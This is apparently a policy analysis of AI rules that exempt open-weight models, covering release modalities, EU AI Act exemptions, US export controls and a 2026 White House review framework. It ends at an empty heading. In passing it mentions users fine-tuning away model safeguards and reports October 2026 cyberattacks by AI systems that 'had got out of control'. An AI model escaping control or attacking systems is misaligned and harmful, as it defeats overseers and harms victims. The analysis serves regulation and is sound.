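# AI rules that exempt open-weight models: what they exempt, how developers respond, and whether the line tracks risk

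## Ways to release a model, and rules that depend on them

In August 2026 the White House told AI companies that the government would review the most capable new closed models for 30 days before release if their developers volunteered them. The scheme excluded open models, which anyone can download, according to people with knowledge of the meetings cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A model is open or closed depending on who can get its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a hosted service, if at all. The developer of an open-weight model makes the weights available for download. Some AI rules, including some in the European Union and the United States, apply in full to closed models but lightly or not at all to open ones. A provision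 that removes or lightens duties for one class of models is a carve-out, and these carve-outs define the class by release modality, which is the way a developer makes a model available. They raise the questions of whether developers release their models differently because of them, and whether the line between open and closed models falls where the risk changes.

### From internal use to open source

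*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range from closed to open into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Four levels are enough for thinking about regulation, because staged release is mostly a timetable for moving between the other levels, and developers keep similar powers whether they offer a model through a website or a programming interface.

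| Release modality | What outsiders get | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it update the model? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or products that staff made with the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access | Answers from the developer's servers | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | A copy to run and modify | Only on its own servers | It can offer a new version | No |
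| Full open source | A copy, broad legal rights, and often training data and code | Only on its own servers | It can offer a new version | No |

When a model is used internally, the developer has complete control over it and outsiders can see almost nothing of how it is used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may connect them to company code or let them launch training runs.

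With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can log requests, limit how many each customer sends and close the accounts of customers who break the terms. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer can also fix the model easily. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, so that the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption if something goes wrong.

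A developer that releases a model's weights loses these controls over the copies on other people's machines. Users can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards unintentionally. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it. A company that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it can't reverse an open release.

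The largest models need hardware that few people own, which somewhat limits who benefits from open weights. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open weights to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. However, people without the hardware can get around this limit by using an open model that another company hosts.

The last step, from open weights to fully open release, is partly a matter of law. The definition that accompanies the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) requires terms that let people use, study, modify and share a system. A licence can withhold some of those rights even when the weights can be downloaded. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the source code and training data. The code and data matter a good deal to researchers who want to know what went into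 a model, but releasing them takes hardly any further control from the developer, who gave up most of it with the weights. The main loss of control therefore occurs in the move from hosted access to open weights, wherever a particular statute draws its line.

The way a model is released can also change over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman describes both cases. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. For those ten days, K3 was a closed model. A rule that depends on how a model is released therefore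 needs to specify the date on which that is judged, and a review before release can rely only on the developer's stated intention.

### Kinds of carve-out

The most direct way to exempt open models is to leave them outside a rule's scope. Under the August 2026 framework, only a closed model can be a "covered frontier model", so the developer of an open model has nothing to submit, however capable the model is.

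A legislature can instead keep open models inside the rule but give their developers fewer duties. According to *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the EU AI Act places a limited set of transparency obligations on providers of open-source general-purpose models, its term for models that can do many different tasks.

A rule can also apply in full to open models only if a further condition is met. The condition may concern the model's capability, whether the developer charges for it, or the size of the company. The EU Act combines lighter duties with a condition of this type, because providers of open-source models that pose "systemic risk" can face additional obligations.

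These designs create different incentives. If open models are out of scope, a developer that publishes its weights saves the whole cost of compliance. If open models carry fewer duties, it saves only the cost of the duties that are lifted. If only models below a capability threshold qualify, developers of the strongest models save little or nothing by opening them, and their decisions matter most for severe risks. However, a threshold gives developers a reason to keep a model just below it, or to argue that the model is below it.

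Rules whose duties begin at release also exempt models that developers never release, though legislators may not have intended this. Kwon and Casper found versions of this gap in all four of the laws and bills they compared. Under a proposed US federal act, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally. California's and New York's statutes mention internal use but leave trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models start when a provider places the model on the market, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines readings under which a company's own business use might or might not count as doing so. The gap matters in practice because an unreleased OpenAI model figured in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller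 AI labs aren't happy*).

If a rule applies only once a model is released and also exempts open-weight models, its full requirements cover only models offered through hosted access. A developer could then avoid those requirements by publishing the model's weights or by keeping the model to itself.

### Regulatory arbitrage and marginal risk

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form of an activity to escape a rule while its substance stays much the same. If a rule covered only access to a model, a company would come close to arbitrage by ending sales of access and selling reports its staff wrote with the model instead. Publishing weights fits the definition less well. The company may keep earning from the same hosted service, which looks like arbitrage, but strangers can now modify the model and nobody can recall it, which is a real change of substance. An exemption can therefore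 change behaviour without producing arbitrage in the strict sense, and such a change could be more serious for safety than arbitrage.

Marginal risk is the expected harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that the UK government coordinated with delegations from 30 countries, recorded high-level agreement that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness.

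Despite this agreement, there is room for dispute about how much risk a release adds, because the answer depends on the baseline. A new release may add almost nothing compared with an equally strong open model already in circulation, but a lot compared with a hosted version of the same model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cautions against assuming that hosted models are safe, though, since users get around their safeguards too. It also points out that defences change in response to new risks, sometimes with help from open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. If each of twenty releases raised risk by 5 percent over the one before, risk would end up at more than two and a half times its starting level.

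An exemption for open-weight models can also look well or badly designed depending on which models are compared. Open models as a group may be less dangerous than closed ones simply because they are weaker, which favours an exemption. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Yet any single model could still be more dangerous with its weights public than kept on a server, which counts against an exemption. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also finds substantial differences in capability and risk within the group, even among the ten most downloaded open-weight models.

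### The case for lighter duties and the case against

Supporters of lighter rules point out that once outsiders have the weights, researchers can study a model's internal workings and test the developer's claims, and customers can run the model on their own machines without depending on one supplier. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and about twenty other organisations made similar arguments in a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They added that defenders of computer systems need models comparable to those attackers use. Some of the signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. That interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it.

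Another argument for exempting open-weight models is that a university group giving a model away has no revenue to pay for audits and can't foresee everything that strangers will build with it. This is a fair point about small developers, but openness is a poor proxy for being small, since Nvidia and Alibaba also publish weights. An exemption based on size would help the university group without exempting large companies.

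Governments may exempt open models for reasons that have little to do with risk or cost. The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants American open-source AI adopted worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An exemption that serves this aim doesn't have to mean that officials think open models are safer.

The case against open release is that developers can neither reverse it nor monitor how the model is used afterward. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because no one can revoke or update them after release. The signatories of the industry letter accept the factual part of this argument. Anthropic has also joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open weights, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia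 come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). So the disagreement is more about what developers owe the public before releasing open models than about whether such models should exist.

Losing control of a model after release is a good reason to exempt open developers from duties they can't perform, such as watching for misuse or recalling a faulty version, but not from testing before release, which they can still do and can do only once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Tse and colleagues go further and propose that open-weight developers act at lower levels of measured capability than closed ones, since nothing after release will catch a mistake. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that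 publishes open models itself, so hostility to openness doesn't explain the proposal. The August 2026 framework does the opposite by applying pre-release review only to closed models.

Eiras and colleagues weighed much the same considerations in 2024. They counted the inability to recall a released model as a drawback, but still judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. They started from the much weaker models of that year and extended their judgement by argument to far more capable systems, while describing the debate about such systems as highly speculative.

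### What would show that a carve-out changed behaviour

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights soon after a government exempts open models. Before attributing the release to the exemption, we would want to know that the rule applied to the developer, or would have applied if it had kept the model closed. We would also want to know that the developer's release practice changed after the rule, and that commercial reasons don't explain the release equally well.

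Kimi K3 is not good evidence that the exemption encourages open releases. Washington's framework relied on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese laboratories had no reason to offer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one policy adviser said the framework was never the right tool for models like K3. Moonshot also announced its plan in July, before the White House presented the exemption. The company was short of computing capacity and had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, so it had an obvious business reason to let others host the model.

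Developers may change how they release models in response to a draft or a rumour, well before a rule takes effect. An exemption might also lead a developer to keep releasing open weights when it would otherwise have stopped. Because that developer's behaviour doesn't change, the effect would be visible only in a comparison with similar developers outside the rule.

The August exemption gives American companies little reason to open their models, because a developer that dislikes the voluntary review can decline it without publishing anything. The exemption may even encourage companies to keep their models closed, since Nolan reports a worry among open developers that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models. A developer that had published its weights to gain the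 exemption could then lose it, and would have no way to get the weights back.

Legal texts establish who is exempt and from what, but not whether anyone responds to the exemption. Formal models can be used to predict when a developer would benefit from an exemption, but their assumptions about costs and rivals may be wrong. Finance and chemicals have had similarly structured rules for longer, though evidence from them applies to AI only by analogy. Release decisions are the most direct evidence of how developers behave, but there are few developers and their motives overlap. Controlled tests measure what people could do with a model, not how many will try. Records of misuse and accidents include only harm that somebody noticed and traced to a model. Tracing is hardest for downloaded copies, so a short record for open models is weak evidence that they are safe.

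## What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that has taken effect in stages, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model becomes part of a system when someone combines it with other components, such as the user interface that turns a language model into a chatbot. Open-source systems and open-source models have different exemptions, and many open-weight models qualify for neither.

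### Open-source systems

Under Article 2(12), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with large exceptions. The exemption, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls total, doesn't cover high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or border control. It also doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 5, which bans practices such as social scoring, or Article 50, which sets transparency rules for systems such as chatbots.

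Those exceptions cover nearly all the systems the Act regulates. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but the Act imposes almost no duties on a closed one either. A company that open-sources a tool for ranking job applicants still has to meet the high-risk requirements. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, describes the open-source exemption as "surprisingly limited", which seems fair.

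Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists one more open-source provision, Article 25(4). It exempts suppliers of open-source components from needing a written agreement with the makers of high-risk systems, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

### Open-source models

Article 53(1) places four duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The provider must keep technical documentation, including details of training and testing and the results of evaluations, and give it to regulators on request. It must give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.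 Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the authorities.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

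The Act's recitals, which set out the reasons for its articles, justify the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that publishing the weights and accompanying information already makes a model transparent (recital 102). Recital 103 withholds the exemption from models that providers monetise. According to recital 104, two duties remain because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

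The Act therefore lifts the duties that publishing a model partly replaces. The replacement is only partial because weights don't come with a record of the developer's tests, and an exempt provider doesn't have to write one for regulators. The recitals don't justify the exemption on the grounds that open models are less dangerous.

Providers of systemic-risk models can't use the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has those capabilities. Whether the model is open or closed, the provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model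 and its hardware from attack. Under Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a provider from these duties.

### What counts as open source

The Act lists the rights that a free and open-source licence must grant (access, usage, modification and distribution) but not the conditions that a developer may attach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) fill in the details. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

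A licence fails the Commission's test if it does any of the following:

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use
- forbids people to redistribute the model or its components
- requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- requires separate commercial licences for particular uses

A licence may require users to credit the developer and to use the same or comparable terms if they pass the model on. The developer may also verify users for safety reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that excluded Europeans would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption, although a developer that clearly keeps its model off the EU market may have no duties there anyway.

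The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use except those about credit and onward distribution, but another accepts proportionate, non-discriminatory terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer that forbids using its model to design weapons would probably qualify, but one that forbids a long list of uses can't be sure.

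The developer must publish the weights and the information about architecture and use in a form clear enough for others to run and modify the model. The information about use must cover at least the input and output types, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code.

The Commission reads monetisation broadly. A developer monetises a model by letting academics use it free but charging businesses, by making users buy support before they can get it, or by hosting it only on the developer's own platform and charging for access or showing advertisements there. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. A developer can still sell optional support, extra tools or premium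 versions as long as people can get and use the model freely. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company in EU law, don't count as monetisation.

The EU's test for open source differs from the definition used by much of the open-source movement. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to release training code and detailed information about training data, and to let people use the system for any purpose. The EU test lets a developer withhold the code and impose some safety restrictions. It is stricter about how the developer makes money, which open-source licences traditionally don't govern. A model can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

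The better definition depends on what the exemption is meant to reward. It makes sense to require code and data if the goal is transparency, but weights and instructions are enough if the goal is to get usable models into circulation. The Act leans toward the second goal, though it recovers some transparency by requiring the training summary from all developers.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the exemption. The Omnibus entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's online edition of the Act marks amended passages, but it marks none in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which still refers to the 2025 guidelines. Articles 2(12) and 54(6) keep their original 2024 wording in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to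 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some of the relief that the Omnibus did add depends on company size. For example, it lowered the maximum fines under most of the rules on AI systems for "small mid-cap" companies, a class just above small and medium-sized ones.

### The same model released in four ways

Suppose a developer based outside the EU trains a general-purpose model with 10^24 operations. The developer could sell access through a paid service, publish the weights under a permissive licence, or publish them under a licence that limits commercial use. In the last column of the table, the developer uses the permissive licence for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Commission treats as posing systemic risk. In both releases under the permissive licence, the developer publishes the required information and doesn't monetise the model.

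| Duty | (a) Paid service | (b) Weights, permissive licence | (c) Weights, commercial use limited | (d) As (b), above 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
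| Notifying the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | Same | Same |

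A developer that moves from the paid service to the permissive release drops three of its five duties. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. These are upper figures for all compliance, and the three duties would account for only part of the cost. Even the full €400,000 would matter little to a large company deciding whether to let competitors host its model.

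The exemption also saves developers less work than one might expect from the number of duties it lifts. A developer that publishes a usable model still has to write down much of what would go in the documentation for other companies. It must also cooperate with the Commission, which can request any further information it needs to assess compliance.

Under the guidelines, hosting counts as monetisation when it is the only way to get the model, so a developer can publish the weights and still sell access to the model without losing the exemption. A developer that sells access first and publishes the weights later would presumably owe the full set of duties in between, because it wouldn't yet meet the conditions for the exemption.

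The exemption probably affects licences more than the decision to publish weights. A developer that publishes weights but restricts commercial use has already lost control of the copies, yet still has all the duties of a closed provider. If it drops the restriction and doesn't monetise the model otherwise, it is freed from three duties without giving up any more technical control. A company that earns most of its money from a closed model would lose much more by publishing the weights than it would save in paperwork.

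Above 10^25 training operations, releasing a model's weights openly doesn't exempt the developer from any of the duties. The cybersecurity duty fits open models badly, because the Commission describes it partly as a way to prevent theft, and anyone can download open weights for free. The duty still makes sense before release, when someone could steal a model that the developer hasn't finished testing.

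The rules on modified models leave another gap. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10^24. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the person who removes them will usually have no duties as a provider. The Act therefore addresses such changes mainly through the original developer's risk assessment.

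The maximum fine is the same in all four cases, at 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a university group. Article 99 sets a lower ceiling for small companies, but only for the fines in that article, and the fines for model providers are in Article 101. The often-quoted maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of turnover applies to prohibited practices.

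The exemption helps small research groups most, because they have little money or legal help. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the Act's separate exemption for scientific research covers in-house use but not publication, so researchers who upload a model alongside a paper may become providers. They add that it is unclear how far such uploads count as the "commercial activity" the Act requires before a model is on the market. The Commission's guidelines list uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. However, models trained with less than about 10^23 operations usually aren't general-purpose models under the guidelines, which spares many academic projects from the rules for general-purpose models.

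### Using the exemption against its purpose

*Red Teaming AI Policy* is about "avoision", conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Yew and colleagues include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense. They sort the strategies by how much of the Act a company still faces:

- **Scope.** The company tries to escape the Act entirely. It might put a human in another country between the AI's output and European customers, then argue that nobody in the EU uses the output.
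- **Exemptions.** The company accepts that the Act applies but claims an exemption, either for scientific research or for open source.
- **Categories.** The company stays inside the Act but aims for a class with lighter duties. It might present a system for schools, which would be high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

Yew and colleagues' main worry about the open-source exemption is open-washing, where a developer claims the exemption while withholding parts of the model or its documentation, putting the model behind a sign-up form, or attaching a restrictive licence. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after their June 2025 paper, address much of this. Under the guidelines, a restrictive licence disqualifies a model, the developer has to publish usable instructions, and a sign-up form that harvests personal data counts as monetisation.

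The guidelines don't address two other forms of open-washing that the paper describes. A developer could publish a model that hardly anyone can afford to run, or publish one without the safety classifiers and watermarking tools that European businesses would need to use it. Either release might satisfy the Commission's test while contributing little to the European economy. But Article 53 doesn't require providers of closed models below the systemic-risk threshold to supply those safety tools either, so the exemption isn't really why they are missing.

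Yew and colleagues also expect companies to use open releases to gain an advantage over competitors. A large company might give a model away so that outsiders improve its software for free, or so that rivals can't charge for theirs. These motives are plausible, but they would exist without the AI Act. A company that can afford to give away a model to weaken its rivals is unlikely to be doing so to avoid writing two documents.

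Developers gain more by staying below 10^25 operations, because that avoids the systemic-risk duties and keeps the open-source exemption available. The guidelines leave some room for this through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The developer doesn't have to count the computation that went into training the existing model, but does have to count the computation used to generate any private training data. A company could therefore train a very large model, distil it into a smaller one, and publish the smaller one with the full exemption. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, so the method would work best for models somewhat less capable than those.

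Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote, and they rely on precedents from other fields. One is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The example shows that an exemption can permit the activity that a rule was meant to limit. But the open-source exemption removes only part of a company's paperwork, so companies have much less incentive to abuse it than Japan had to abuse the whaling exemption.

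### Is the exemption too narrow?

Open-source developers complain that the Act exempts them from too little. inno3, a French consultancy, calls the exclusion of open AI from the Act "largely formal" because the copyright and training-summary duties remain. That description is fair, but it is a weaker argument for exempting developers from more, since rights holders can learn almost nothing from published weights about whose work was used in training.

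The monetisation rule is harder on companies that try to earn money from open models. Recital 103 could be read as denying the exemption to any company that earns anything from a model, even from technical support. But under the guidelines, a start-up that publishes weights under a permissive licence keeps the exemption for the free model even if it sells optional support or a more advanced version.

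The complaint is stronger for dual licensing, where a company gives a model to researchers and charges commercial users. The company may be small and European, and its model may be useful to many people who pay nothing, but it has the same duties as a closed provider. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the exemption. If the exemption is meant to increase the supply of models that any business can use, a company that charges businesses hasn't contributed to that. But if it is meant to help small developers compete, it excludes some of the companies it should help and covers large ones that can afford to give models away.

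### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't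 name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that Brussels sent its first AI Act letters to more than thirty recipients. It says the copyright questions went especially to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published training summaries. If so, developers of exempt open models could be among those providers, because they must still publish a training summary.

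The Commission then turned to security incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). In mid-November the AI Office was still briefing the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The only steps reported so far are requests for information, and none of the reported cases depends on the open-source exemption. Developers therefore don't yet know how strictly the Commission will apply its own tests for licences and monetisation.

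The Commission's power to order a recall is much less effective for open-weight models, because a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission would have to rely mainly on the developer's evaluation and risk assessment before release for open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold.

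## What US rules exempt

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. How it treats open models depends on export law, a series of presidential actions and the laws of California and New York. The export rule is the oldest of these and may also benefit developers the most.

### Published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Under its Export Administration Regulations, disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

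These regulations don't cover most published information. Under section 734.7, software or technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on a public website is enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion with the First Amendment and free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, since requiring a licence to send a file to Germany achieves little once anyone there can download it.

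Programmers tested a similar exemption in the 1990s. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries. The US government treated strong encryption software as a munition at the time. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported PGP illegally, and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

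In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. A disk with the same code would have needed an export licence, but the government didn't stop people from exporting books. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version in volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages. Over 70 volunteers in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, then released a version that had left the United States legally.

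Officials defended treating printed encryption code differently from the same code on disk. When the engineer Philip Karn asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints encryption code, the State Department allowed export of the book but not of a disk containing the same code. The Commerce Department kept the distinction when it took over encryption controls at the end of 1996, and largely dropped it in 2000.

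The PGP book was almost pure regulatory arbitrage, because it changed only the medium of the code. It did little to make PGP more available to foreigners, since the software had circulated abroad since 1991. But it gave them a copy that nobody had exported illegally, which would have mattered to a company that wanted to use it.

AI developers can publish a model's weights by posting them online, but the exclusion for published material has limits. A licence that forbids people to pass the weights on might mean that the model isn't "published". The Commerce Department can also write exceptions to the exclusion for published files that it considers dangerous. Since 2020, for example, the regulations have covered files posted online that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer.

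### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies based in closely allied countries had easier terms.

The rule excluded published weights, however much computation was used to train them. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exclusion had no practical effect in early 2025, because the largest well-documented open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with only about 4 × 10^25 operations. But if a developer had later published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, weaker closed models trained with 2 × 10^26 would also have been exempt.

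The rule applied the marginal-risk argument that keeping a closed model from foreign buyers does little good if they can download a better one. But any company in the world, including a Chinese one, could have loosened American controls on closed models by publishing a stronger model, and the rule had no provision for the case where that open model was itself dangerous. BIS said the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

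The controls never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Since no developer had to comply, we can't tell from this rule whether an exemption of this kind leads companies to publish weights.

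### When openness attracted more scrutiny

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, now marked defunct in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, gave open developers no exemption. It required developers to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and to include safety test results and the measures that protected the weights. A separate section covered only models with widely available weights. It identified the risk that users could remove the safeguards from such models, and it directed the Commerce Department to study the models' risks and benefits.

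The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the resulting report in July 2024. The NTIA judged open weights by marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended instead that the government collect evidence about open models, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and keep the ability to restrict future models if the evidence warranted it.

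President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In practice, developers could publish weights freely before and after, so the revocation changed only how much the government would know. Leaving open models out of a review gives up one of the best chances to collect the evidence the NTIA wanted, because officials could otherwise see a model before anyone had downloaded it.

### The June 2026 order and the August framework

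*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. It directs officials to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

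A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also bars using this part to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

The order's sequence of government, trusted partners and then everyone else suits a hosted model best, because the developer can open access in stages. But the developer of an open model could follow it too, by hosting the model for officials and partners first and publishing the weights afterward.

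The framework that officials previewed to companies on 4 August defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed the exclusion of open models. The order had called for a threshold based on cyber capabilities, so the framework added the condition that a model be closed.

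Besides waiting a month for the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access, according to Axios. Officials asked for versions as close to release as possible. The limits on employees are unusual because most AI rules don't cover internal use, but these limits would last only as long as the review.

Officials gave no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework states that it doesn't restrict open models "once they've been released", which leaves open whether the government could ask to see one beforehand. The reports use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, so it isn't clear whether the exemption covers a model with downloadable weights but a restrictive licence.

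Outsiders can't settle these points by reading the framework, because the White House decided not to publish it. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president in a letter to release the framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and right signed the letter, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

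### Changes since August

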